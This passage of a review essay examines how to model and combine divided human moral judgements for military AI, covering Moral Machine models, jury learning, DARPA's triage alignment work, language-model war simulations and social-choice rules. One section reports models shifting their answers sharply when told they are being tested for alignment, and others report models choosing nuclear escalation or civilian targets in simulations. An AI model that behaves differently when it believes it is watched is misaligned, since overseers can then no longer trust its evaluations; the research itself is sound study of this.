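Kim and colleagues tested the model on the Moral Machine, where each session has 13 dilemmas built from 20 kinds of character. The model describes the characters by features such as age, sex and whether they are crossing on a red light. It learned from a respondent's first eight choices and predicted the other five better than versions that gave everyone the same weights or a version that estimated each person's weights separately. Adding respondents, up to 128, improved the model's predictions but not those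 of the version that estimated people separately, because that version cannot use one person's choices to learn about another.

The 1,727 American respondents also took longer to answer when the model gave each option a probability close to 50%. Response times might therefore help to identify unsure respondents, even when each person answers only a few questions. People also answer slowly when a text is long or confusing, but a survey of officers should at least record response times.

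When a group has split into camps, the weakest assumption is that people follow a single bell-shaped distribution. Its centre would lie between the camps, where there may be nobody. Adding more distributions or having the program search for subgroups can help if enough people have answered.

A designer can also misuse individual weights by averaging them before predicting choices. Suppose that 57 per cent of judges have a d of 10, which makes them almost certain to choose A, and 43 per cent have a d of −10. The average d is 1.4, and the formula predicts from this that 80 per cent will choose A. Predicting each person's choice and then averaging the predictions gives the correct 57 per cent.

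### Choosing a panel

Jury learning, a program by Gordon and colleagues, also models individuals. It learns from many labelled comments how each person tends to respond, rather than describing people by a short list of moral weights, and predicts how each person would label a new comment. The user chooses the make-up of a jury, for instance six men and six women from several ethnic groups. The program repeatedly draws people who fit the description, predicts their labels and combines them into a result. It also shows who would dissent, and finds the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the decision.

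When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries for toxic comments, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members that the original data set implied. Their choices changed 14 per cent of the program's classifications. Jury learning also predicted jurors' ratings more accurately than a standard model of the aggregate did, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

In a close military case, the verdict could easily depend on how many people from each profession happen to answer the survey. In the earlier invented example, the military experts leaned towards the ground assault and the humanities experts towards the air strike. With the survey's 51 military and 35 humanities experts, the assault wins by 42 per cent to 40. With equal numbers from each profession and the same opinions within each, the air strike would win by 44 per cent to 38.

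Jury learning makes the choice of panel visible but offers no reason to prefer one panel over another. It also cannot represent people who are missing from the data. If nobody who lives near an enemy headquarters has judged any scenarios, the user can reserve half of the seats for such people, but the dataset contains no one to fill them. The method also needs many answers from identifiable people, and 86 experts with six answers each would be far too few for a model to learn to predict answers to new scenarios from their text.

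### Scoring predictions on new people and new scenarios

The agreement rate is a poor way to score a probabilistic model, because it counts only whether the option the model rates most probable matches the answer. Log loss uses the probability that the model gave to each person's answer. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better. The table shows the scores of four models for a scenario in which 57 per cent of people choose A.

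| Predicted probability of A | Agreement rate | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% (tossing a coin) | 0.693 |
| 0.57 | 57% | 0.683 |
| 0.95 | 57% | 1.317 |
| 1.00 | 57% | infinite |

The last three models have the same agreement rate, but log loss heavily penalises the two overconfident ones. A yes-or-no model like REV corresponds to the bottom row unless its designers add a stated degree of doubt. The best score in the table is barely better than a coin toss because the scenario divides people so evenly.

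If everyone is unsure, no model can achieve an average log loss below 0.683. If the judges fall into camps with firm views, a model that has learned each person's camp can do far better, since giving every actual choice a probability of 0.95 produces a log loss of only 0.05. We can therefore also test which case we are in by comparing a model of the group with a model of individuals, as long as we score them on answers that weren't used to fit them.

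The meaning of a model's test score depends on which data the researcher held out when fitting it. The researcher can hold out some people's answers to test whether the model describes others like them, or whole scenarios to test whether it has learned something about the principles that applies elsewhere. Kim and colleagues measured how accurately the model predicted new choices by people whose earlier choices it had been fitted to, in dilemmas generated by the same random process. Their result is therefore little evidence of how well the model would predict the choices of new people or choices in another kind of dilemma.

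A choice model can at least make predictions where REV's ranking alone could not. Suppose the judges' answers give a d of 0.5 for civilians against proportionality and 0.2 for necessity against proportionality. The difference is 0.3, so the model predicts that 57 per cent will put civilians ahead of necessity in a scenario not used to fit it. But the six war scenarios would barely test such predictions. With about 70 experts expressing a preference in each scenario, chance alone would typically move a share by about 6 percentage points, as much as the shares differ between scenarios.

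Researchers should also include close cases in the test set and report the results for them separately. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models can appear to match people in clear cases of kidney allocation and differ sharply from them in contested ones. An average over mostly clear cases would hide that difference.

### Matching one trusted decision-maker

All these methods start from a group. In the Moment, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA (2022), instead builds software to match particular people whom others trust. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, explained that the usual ways of evaluating AI need people to agree on the right outcome, and that in difficult decisions they don't.

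The first test case was battlefield triage, which means deciding whom to treat first when there are too few medics or supplies. DARPA (2023) assigned some teams to measure the attributes that shape people's decisions. It assigned other teams, including the software company Kitware, to build programs that express those attributes. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes a numerical score for how closely a program matches a person. The evaluation was to test whether a better match makes people more willing to delegate a decision.

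Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published a data set for this work. It has 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes:

| Attribute | What someone with a high value tends to do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the rules even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
| Fairness | Treat people alike, whatever their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
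| Risk aversion | Prefer the more predictable outcome, even if it is somewhat worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Keep treating current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favour patients who have behaved well or did not cause their own injury | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Save the most people, even if some patients get less care | 21 |

The researchers described an attribute to a language model and told it to decide like someone with a high or low value of it. In the most elaborate version, the model answered each question five times under the intended instruction and five times under the opposite one, and each answer under the opposite instruction counted against the option chosen. Llama 2 13B, the best of the four models, picked the intended option about half of the time without instructions. With this method, it did so 83 per cent of the time for high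 values and 86 per cent for low ones. Falcon 7B stayed near 50 per cent. Both models are old, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

A high score shows that a model can follow a description of a value, but not that it would decide as any real medic does, because the scenario's author chose the correct label and at least one other researcher reviewed it. The labels were meant to be obvious to people. Each scenario also tests only one attribute, so the scores reveal little about how someone would weigh fairness against saving the most lives, and two medics who both value fairness may differ on that. *DecisionFlow* (2025) enlarges the data set with 200 variations that a language model wrote and the researchers kept, which adds text to test on but no further evidence about medics.

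Some of the attributes are controversial. In a scenario from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has the more serious injuries, and the program treats the thief first by default. The example then sets the program to a high level of moral desert, which means considering what each patient deserves. A program could perfectly match a medic who holds that value, but many other medics would consider the match a fault. An army that uses this approach still has to decide which values a trusted person may pass on to a machine.

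The latest results come mostly from the organisations doing the work. Kitware reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its first-phase programs matched people on several attributes, beat baseline models and received higher trust ratings. McVay, who works for CACI, the company that ran the evaluation, gives the main result as "Alignment Predicts Trust" in the slides *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the second phase, which began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, where defenders must balance keeping data secret against keeping systems running.

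It is plausible that people trust a program more when it decides as they would. Such trust shows that they are willing to delegate decisions to the program, but it doesn't show that the decisions deserve trust. Two officers could each trust a program matched to their own values, even if the two programs recommended opposite actions. DARPA (2025) was still seeking research on which attributes predict trust, and wrote in a document for prospective contractors, "We need to understand what to align to".

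### Learning how context shifts judgements

One person's weights may also differ between classes of scenario, but Reed and colleagues expected such classes to be hard to define. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) used a program to find the classes from people's judgements. They collected 300 short scenarios about six kinds of action, including killing to protect someone, euthanasia and stealing. In an online survey, 101 people chose whether to blame the person who acted, support them or remain neutral.

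A language model first reduces each scenario to its central action, such as shooting a stranger. For each action, the program then groups scenarios in which people's answers were divided in similar proportions, and starts a new group when a scenario fits no existing one. A language model lists features that the scenarios in a group share, and the program learns how much weight to give each feature. The program uses these weights to assign a new scenario to a group, and predicts that group's most common verdict.

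The predictions matched the majority verdict about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for language models asked directly for a verdict. Random guessing among the three possible answers would match about 33 per cent of the time, so the language models were a weak baseline. A rule that always gave the most common verdict for each action would have been a better one.

In one published example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 59 per cent of people supported the farmer, 24 per cent were neutral and 18 per cent blamed him. The program assigned the scenario to the right group, but its published scores, converted to probabilities in the standard way, give that group only about a 38 per cent chance and another group 28 per cent. Reporting only the most common verdict in the most likely group hides both the program's uncertainty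 and the disagreement among people. Averaging the predicted splits over all the groups would preserve more of both.

The coding of the scenario also looks wrong. The features include "Armed attacker", but the text does not say that the stranger was armed or attacking anyone. If the label refers to the stranger, the program has added a fact that would change many people's verdict. In a military scenario, the same mistake could make a civilian look like a legitimate target, as may have happened when the Australian trainees mistook a camera for a rifle.

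The percentages for the farmer match 10, 4 and 3 people out of 17. With so few judges, chance could easily shift the 59 per cent by 12 points, and it may also lead the program to put two similar scenarios in different groups. But the researchers divided the scenarios among six groups of participants, so each person probably judged about 50, far more than the eight choices from which Kim and colleagues estimated individual weights. The survey could therefore help to show whether people who disagree about the farmer also disagree consistently about other killings.

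## Do language models reproduce the range of human judgements about war?

Every method of fitting a model to people who disagree needs many human answers, but officers and military lawyers are slow and expensive to survey. Researchers might use a language model instead of a panel, since it can answer the same scenario thousands of times in an afternoon. Most direct comparisons with people concern everyday dilemmas, where language models match human judgements fairly well when people agree but badly when they don't. Most recent studies of language models and war have no human answers to compare with.

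### The majority and the spread

Suppose that 57 of 100 officers prefer an air strike and 43 prefer a ground assault. A researcher gives a language model the same scenario 100 times, and it picks the air strike 95 times. A test that compares only the most common answers would score the model as correct, even though it picked the air strike 38 percentage points more often than the officers did. A general who saw only the model's answers would think that hardly any officers preferred the assault.

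The agreement rate wouldn't reveal the problem either, because any model that nearly always gives the more popular answer scores well on it, as REV did. The problem shows up only when we compare the model's answers to the same question with each other. Two of them match about 90 per cent of the time, while two officers picked at random would agree only 51 per cent of the time.

### One sentence in the prompt

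A language model's answers can change a great deal with the prompt, so a researcher has to decide which answers to use before comparing the model with people. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 language models from 13 developers to play the leader of a country considering a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost as either low or high, giving 32 versions of the decision. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times for every version.

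Chupilkin then repeated the exercise with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, making 12,800 judgements in all. With this addition, the average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and the average fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell the most, from 26.8 to 0.06, so it refused nearly every war regardless of the forecasts.

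The sentence also changed which forecasts mattered. Because it squeezed the scores into a narrower range, Chupilkin measured each effect in standard deviations of a model's own scores:

| Forecast changed from low to high | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
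| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

Without the sentence mentioning human values in the prompt, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims had the largest for the other three. With the sentence, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models and the chance of success for eight. The order changed mainly because the arguments for war lost much of their influence. The effect of civilian victims increased only slightly, and that increase could be due to chance.

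By a rough calculation from the table, a single set of additive weights for all the models explains about 63 per cent of the variation in the standardised scores without the added sentence, but only about 38 per cent with it. The sentence therefore also made the answers harder to predict from the facts of the case, at least with a simple shared rule.

The experiment had no human participants, so it shows that the models' judgements are unstable but not whether 7.3 or 20.7 is closer to what people would say. Dill and Schubiger's conjoint experiment can't provide that comparison, because their respondents chose between attacks in a war that had already begun. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were being deceptive. People change their answers under scrutiny too, as the Israeli officers in the proportionality survey may have done. But a researcher who wanted to use a model in place of a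 human panel would need human answers to choose between two prompts that produce very different results.

### Unstable answers and divided opinions

A model may give different answers to the same prompt, which can look like a range of opinion. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Half were crises in which a state must decide how far to escalate. The models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

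All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM did so in 23 per cent. On average, the models chose one of these in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

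The 43 per cent figure makes the models sound more divided than they were. A model that gives its most common answer 84 per cent of the time will give it five times in a row only about 42 per cent of the time. A model can therefore be too unreliable for a commander to trust and still give a much narrower range of answers than a panel of experts. Its variation also differs from disagreement between two officers, who may each have reasons and will probably take a similar view of the next case. A model can give two different answers to one prompt even though neither the scenario nor the model has changed.

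Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, partly because experts can disagree so starkly that a fair baseline would need a wide range of people. That is a good reason not to rely on a handful of experts, but without human answers we can't say whether 8 or 23 per cent is closer to expert opinion. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* leaves a similar question open. In this 2025 study's simulated conflicts, every model selected some civilian targets, but some did so more often than others. An army that replaced its human panel with one of these models would also be choosing a set of values.

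### Comparisons with people

The clearest evidence on whether models reproduce the range of human judgements comes from advice on everyday problems. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 scenarios in which someone must choose between two courses of action, such as an empathetic one and a detached one. Ten people judged each scenario. The researchers then asked 25 models for advice, 20 times per scenario, and told them to choose one action.

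Where the people split about evenly, a model still gave its more common recommendation in over 91 per cent of its answers on average. Taking one answer from each of ten models of different families increased disagreement only a little, with the more common recommendation making up over 83 per cent of the answers. Chance doesn't explain this result, because the more common side in ten tosses of a fair coin would make up about 62 per cent on average. Where people largely agreed, even some of the leading models recommended the opposite in 15 to 20 per cent of cases.

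The instruction to commit ruled out hedged advice, but a model could still choose different actions on different runs. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't say that a model ought to copy the human split when it gives advice, and a person who asks for help may not want an answer drawn at random from public opinion. But a researcher who uses the model to find out what people think needs it to reproduce that split.

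Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found the same weakness in models' moral verdicts. They took 1,618 personal dilemmas, with an average of 32 human verdicts each, from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They rewrote the posts so that models would be less likely to recognise them. For each dilemma, they compared the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did. The average gap was between 23 and 34 percentage points for the ten models, all from 2024 or early 2025, and 22 points for a panel that combined them. In the most contested dilemmas, the panel's gap was about 30 points.

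These gaps are larger than they may seem. The dilemmas were spread almost evenly from split verdicts to unanimous ones, so by a rough calculation, a program that always predicted a 50:50 split would have had an average gap of about 25 points.

Russo and colleagues tried two ways of widening the range of answers. Telling a model to answer as a forum user of a certain age and gender did not help, but giving it a list of values to apply did. They drew these lists at random, weighting each value by how often commenters on that topic had appealed to it. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 points to 5 in the most contested dilemmas.

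The last figure needs checking, because a 50:50 prediction would also miss by about 5 points there, and 32 random answers from a model with exactly the right probabilities would typically miss by 7 points. The method also drew its values from the commenters' own explanations, so it may not work as well on another subject. To apply it to war, researchers would first have to ask many people about war.

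*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) used dilemmas somewhat closer to military ones. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. The study compared 22 models with 132 people on 20 scenarios. For each scenario, it classed the people's answers and each model's answers as mostly in favour of breaking the moral rule, mostly against, or divided (40 to 60 per cent in favour). The six models whose scores are listed matched the people's class in 7 to 13 of the 20 scenarios. Random guessing would match in about 7.

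This is a coarse test of spread, because a 61 per cent majority among people and unanimous answers from a model fall into the same class. The human figures are also imprecise. Each scenario had up to four versions and each person saw only one, so perhaps 33 people judged each version. The margin of error on their split would be about 17 percentage points either way, enough to move a divided scenario into another class.

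People became more willing to break the rule when the person in danger was close to them (by 12 points), when the text described suffering vividly (11 points) and when it spelled out the benefits (8 points). Most models, by contrast, responded most strongly to the benefits. A model that matched people on the original scenario did not necessarily change its answer when they did, so a good match on six war scenarios would be weak evidence of a match on a seventh with a different emphasis.

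A model can also reach the same verdict as most people but give different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) collected verdicts and explanations from people and models for 500 moral questions. Models often agreed with the majority verdict, but their explanations gave different weight than people's did to considerations such as harm, respect, promises and what people deserve. Written explanations may not reveal how a model or a person reached a verdict, but the difference still matters for a panel whose reasons a commander is supposed to read.

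### Older models and newer ones

An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared language models with 214 national security experts in a war game. The experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams. In the game, an American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait, and an American autonomous weapon later caused Chinese casualties by mistake.

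The game had 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of them with no statistically significant difference in frequency. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With just 48 human teams, the test could have missed moderate differences, so these counts probably overstate how closely the models matched the experts.

The simulated teams also lacked the range of views that makes a panel useful. Their members rarely disagreed, even when the prompt demanded a discussion. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what the teams did. Human teams that de-escalated in the first round acted aggressively in the second 65 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for teams that had been aggressive from the start. For GPT-4o, the figures were 86 and 100 per cent, so the two groups differed less.

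Early work with the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas found a different fault, which was that models often exaggerated human preferences. Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with the human players. The models often favoured the same choices as people, but so strongly that a mild human preference became almost a rule. A larger follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), found the same exaggeration in some later models, whose preferences exceeded the human ones by more than about 30 percentage points. Other models reversed human priorities.

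Nobody has repeated the war game in these studies with current models, which may well play pacifists more convincingly. But newer models have not steadily come closer to the range of human judgements. Sauter and Schirmer found that most developers' newer models followed moral rules more firmly, even on dilemmas chosen because they had no obvious answer. Older models were often almost evenly divided on such dilemmas, though this may have reflected uncertainty more than an understanding of human disagreement.

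*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more capable models differed more from a representative sample of American adults. Most models gave too much weight to the moral concerns that liberals emphasise and too little to those that conservatives do. The sample of questions and answers was small. If the result holds for judgements about war, it could matter a great deal on a panel meant to represent officers, because the concerns they underweight usually include loyalty and authority.

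### Standing in for a panel

On this evidence, a language model cannot replace a panel of human judges on military cases. Models match people worst on contested cases, which are the ones that most need a panel. The most successful correction required human answers, so at best it could extend a panel's answers to new cases. A model may still help test a questionnaire, for example by listing the facts that a scenario leaves out before anyone sends it to officers.

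Most existing tests could not have justified using a model in this way. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) reviewed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, and only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the standard. A single standard makes sense when a question has an agreed answer. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), for example, scores models against military doctrine, and the best models were right over 93 per cent of the time in most categories. But a high score does not establish that a model can predict how officers would divide over a case that the rules of engagement leave open.

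A fair test would put the same new military scenarios, including both clear cases and dilemmas, to officers, lawyers, members of the public and the models, and let all of them answer "neither". The researchers would need enough people to know how large a gap to expect by chance. If 57 per cent of officers favour an air strike, two panels of 100 officers will differ by about 6 percentage points on average, while two panels of 10 will differ by about 18. A model that came within 6 points of the first panel of 100 would match it about as well as a second panel of that size would.

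Matching the totals would not be enough, because the experts in the six-scenario survey split in much the same proportions every time. A random-number generator set to those proportions would reproduce the spread almost perfectly with no information about the scenarios. The researchers should therefore also check whether the model predicts which scenarios divide people more, whether its simulated judges are consistent (one who puts civilians first in one case tends to do so in the next), and whether simulated Americans and Israelis differ as the real officers did.

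Finally, the researchers would have to repeat the test with different wordings, including one that mentions the test and one that doesn't. If the gap between the model and the human panel changed by more than the 6 points expected between two human panels, the result would depend on the prompt as well as the model. The researchers would also have to test the developer's next release, because none of these results carries over to a new version.

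## How can conflicting moral judgements be combined into one decision?

A survey can record that 57 per cent of officers prefer an air strike and 43 per cent a ground assault, but the army can carry out only one of them. Designers of a machine that acts on people's judgements need a rule for combining those judgements into one decision. The study of such rules, known as social choice, goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century.

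In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) considers why designers might want a machine to follow society's combined views instead of their own. People should arguably have a say in decisions that affect them, and a crowd may judge better than one person. Some designers would also prefer to leave ethics to others, but Baum argues that they can't, because they still have to choose whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The machine can't learn these choices from society either, because it would first need to know whom to ask. Votes on who can vote raise the same problem. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

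### Who counts?

The designer of a moral model could give officers' judgements more weight, because officers know what weapons do and how plans go wrong, and they will have to answer for the result. The law also judges an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided. But much of officers' advantage is in predicting results, so the designer could instead ask them what an attack would achieve and ask a wider group whether that would justify the deaths. Officers also have a stake in whether an attack is judged to be justified, because sparing civilians often means risking their own soldiers.

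Ethicists can tell an unnecessary attack from a disproportionate one, and they notice when a verdict conflicts with a principle the same person accepts. But their verdicts on trolley cases were no steadier than other people's. The case for having them write the questions and challenge the draft answers is therefore stronger than the case for giving them extra votes.

Citizens have a good claim to decide which wars their army fights and how much risk its soldiers should accept, because the army acts in their name and spends their taxes, and they may suffer if the enemy retaliates. Their claim to judge a particular attack is weaker, since the people attacked usually belong to another country.

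If we count people because a decision affects them, the civilians at risk have as strong a claim to be counted as anyone. None of the surveys of officers, academics and the American public set out to include people in the position of the villagers in the border scenario. An army can hardly poll a village before attacking it, and most villagers would probably say that no attack was acceptable. But researchers could ask people who have lived through bombing elsewhere. Baum discusses using such substitutes, which he calls measurement by proxy, for future generations and animals. Proxies could also represent the village's children, whom surveys of adults leave out. If the villagers' interest in surviving were a reason to exclude them, officers' interest in protecting their troops would be a reason to exclude officers too.

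Who is on the panel can determine the outcome of a vote. In the proportionality survey, American officers named much higher limits on civilian deaths in an attack on the headquarters than Israeli officers did. A majority of the Americans who named a limit would approve an attack likely to kill 100 civilians, but a majority of the Israelis would not.

Whoever controls the panel can also abuse this control. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers people who try to change the make-up of society itself, even through genocide. A rule that counted only the views of a war's survivors would give an army an incentive to kill those who objected.

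### What should designers measure?

Different ways of measuring one person's values can give different results. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, but one that followed her stated views on how people ought to drive would save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity, partly because the researchers used different methods.

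An officer might name a limit of 30 civilian deaths in a questionnaire after approving real strikes that she expected to kill 60 civilians. Her past decisions show what she does under pressure, with better information than a questionnaire provides. But they include some she regrets, and a machine that learned from them would repeat those too.

Some theorists would measure what people would think after full and careful reflection. But someone must decide what counts as good reflection, and the results may not be better. Baum gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned his way to the view that it is wrong to have children. In a more modest version, researchers would give a panel the facts, let its members argue, and then ask for their judgements again. Discussion can correct misunderstandings but also produce groupthink, so researchers should keep the judgements from both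 before and after.

### Majority votes

Condorcet's jury theorem is the best-known argument for trusting a majority. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and each judge independently has the same chance of choosing the right one. If that chance is above 50 per cent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the panel grows. If the chance is below 50 per cent, a larger panel is less likely to be right.

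| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 51 judges is right | Majority of 501 judges is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 76% | 99% |
| 45% | 24% | 1% |

The theorem assumes a right answer that does not depend on the vote, and many hard scenarios may have no such answer. Baum finds the same problem in any appeal to the wisdom of crowds. We can say that a crowd judges better only if we already have a standard of better judgement, but people often favour voting because they don't want designers to impose one.

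Even when there is a standard for the right decision, judges may meet it less than half the time. The Australian trainees apparently made the right decision in only about 30 per cent of the sharper clips of a person with a camera. Fifty-one judges who each had that chance of being right would almost never produce a correct majority.

Officers who attended the same academies and studied the same cases are also unlikely to judge independently. Suppose their training suits 60 per cent of scenarios, where each officer is right 75 per cent of the time, and misleads them in the rest, where each is right 25 per cent of the time. On average, an officer is still right 55 per cent of the time. But a majority vote of 51 officers will be right in nearly all the suitable scenarios and wrong in nearly all the misleading ones, so it will be right only about 60 per cent of the time. Adding another 450 officers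 with the same training would not help. Adding aid workers or lawyers might, even if they were individually no more accurate, because they would probably make different mistakes.

### Votes on reasons

People can vote on a strike directly, or on the principles that should decide it. Suppose that three officers agree that a strike is permissible only if it is both necessary and proportionate:

| Officer | Necessary? | Proportionate? | Strike? |
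|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each officer is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the strike that the two conditions together would permit. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It can also arise in large panels. If 60 per cent of a large panel think the strike is necessary, 60 per cent think it is proportionate, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36 per cent will accept both conditions.

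A model that learned from votes on the principles would therefore approve the strike, and a model that learned from the verdicts would reject it. Voting on the principles gives a commander reasons to check and apply to the next case. Voting on the verdict follows what most of the panel would do, but the members may not share a reason for it. For attacks that endanger civilians, it seems sensible to require a majority on each principle and on the strike itself, because a model that used only the votes on the principles would approve an attack that two out of three officers think is wrong.

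### Rankings and cycles

A panel could rank the four principles by taking a majority vote on each of the six pairs. But only 24 of the 64 possible results form a consistent order, and the other 40 contain a cycle. Condorcet showed that a cycle can arise even if every voter has a consistent ranking. Baum gives the standard example with three voters, which looks like this with principles of war:

| Officer | Most important | Next | Least important |
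|---|---|---|---|
| X | Protecting civilians | Necessity | Proportionality |
| Y | Necessity | Proportionality | Protecting civilians |
| Z | Proportionality | Protecting civilians | Necessity |

Two of the three officers rank protecting civilians above military necessity, two rank necessity above proportionality, and two rank proportionality above protecting civilians. No principle therefore has a majority over both of the others. If a designer uses a majority vote to choose between two principles, and then between the winner and the third, the result depends on which pair is compared first.

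If three officers ranked three principles at random, their majority preferences would form a cycle one time in 18. Cycles would be rarer among people who mostly share a ranking. The majority preferences in the six-scenario survey formed a consistent order, but the margins were narrow. Suppose 57 per cent of all experts with a preference favour the more popular side in each scenario, and their answers to different scenarios are unrelated. By a rough calculation, new panels of 71 such experts would produce inconsistent majority preferences about three times in ten.

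Cycles are part of a more general problem. As *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) explains, Kenneth Arrow and others proved that any rule that combines individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking must violate at least one condition that seems very mild. A designer who uses such a rule therefore has to decide which condition to give up.

A panel could weigh preferences by how strongly people hold them. If X and Y barely distinguish between two principles while Z cares a great deal, the panel could follow Z. But comparing strength of feeling between people is difficult, especially when they hold what psychologists call protected values, which they refuse to trade for anything. One officer may believe that an army must never knowingly kill a child, and another that it must never abandon its own wounded. In a scenario where the army must do one or the other, both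 objections have unlimited strength. Capping their strength would let the panel weigh them against each other but would misrepresent what both officers believe.

### Combining numbers

If people say how many civilian deaths they would permit, the designer can take an average. Suppose five judges answer 0, 2, 5, 10 and 200. The median is 5 and the mean is 43.4. Four of the five would consider a limit of 43 too high.

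The median works like a majority vote, since three of the five judges would permit an attack that killed 5 civilians but only two would permit one that killed 6. It also gives judges little reason to lie. If the judge who wants 200 answered 1,000 instead, the mean would rise to 203.4 but the median would not change. Under the mean, even the judge who wants 10 could gain by answering 0, which would pull the result down towards 10.

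But the median can also ignore a large minority. If the answers were 0, 0, 200, 200 and 200, the median would be 200, however strongly the first two judges objected. A designer who thinks a wrongful attack is worse than a missed opportunity can require more than a bare majority. If four of the original five judges had to agree, the limit would be 2. The designer cannot choose between 2, 5 and 43.4 on statistical grounds, because each reflects a view about how much agreement should be required before killing someone.

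### From the Moral Machine to a voting system

The Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, is the largest experiment whose data anyone has used to try such a rule. Some of its dilemmas isolate a single contrast, such as young against old, while others mix the characters at random. The experiment began as a study of how people make these choices, but Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used its data to automate the choices in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*.

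The researchers used 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They estimated how much weight each person gave to every feature of a dilemma, such as the number of children, and then averaged everyone's weights. The resulting program uses the average weights to score the options and picks the one with the highest score. Averaging in advance matters because there isn't time to run 1.3 million models when a car is about to crash.

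Noothigattu and colleagues compared this shortcut with a slower method that sampled individual models and combined their rankings. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods picked the same winner 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. The shortcut therefore loses little compared with the slower method, but the test can't show that the real voters would have chosen the same winner, because both methods use the same estimated weights. Those weights may be inaccurate. In a simulation with 20 voters, weights estimated from 30 choices per voter produced the correct winner only 84.3 per cent of the time. The researchers expect much of the error to cancel out across the many real voters.

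They also proved that, under their summary model, an option with the highest average score wins or ties under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, likewise found many rules with desirable properties in this kind of setting. The choice of rule may still matter if the population consists of two camps. The proof depends on the summary model representing society as one set of average weights plus random noise, and this averaging removes the disagreement that would make the rules pick different winners.

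The approach would need changes before anyone could use it in war. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the dilemmas leave out probabilities and degrees of harm, both of which matter in almost every attack. They also question whether gender and profession should affect who lives. The car in the dilemmas must hit someone, whereas a commander can usually hold fire. A military system would have to include that option, and adding an option can change which of the others wins.

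### The vote inside preference learning

Some designers combine people's judgements by vote without realising it. Chatbot developers, for example, commonly train their systems on people's choices between pairs of answers. A program scores every answer so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. This method treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion.

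Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people really do differ, the scores rank the options as the Borda count would. This voting rule gives an option one point for every option below it on each voter's list. The proof assumes unlimited data, with all pairs compared equally often. In the simplest case, training settles when the scores correctly predict each option's number of wins, so the option with the most wins gets the highest score.

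The following example adapts one from their proofs to ten officers and three plans:

| Number of officers | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Third choice (0 points) |
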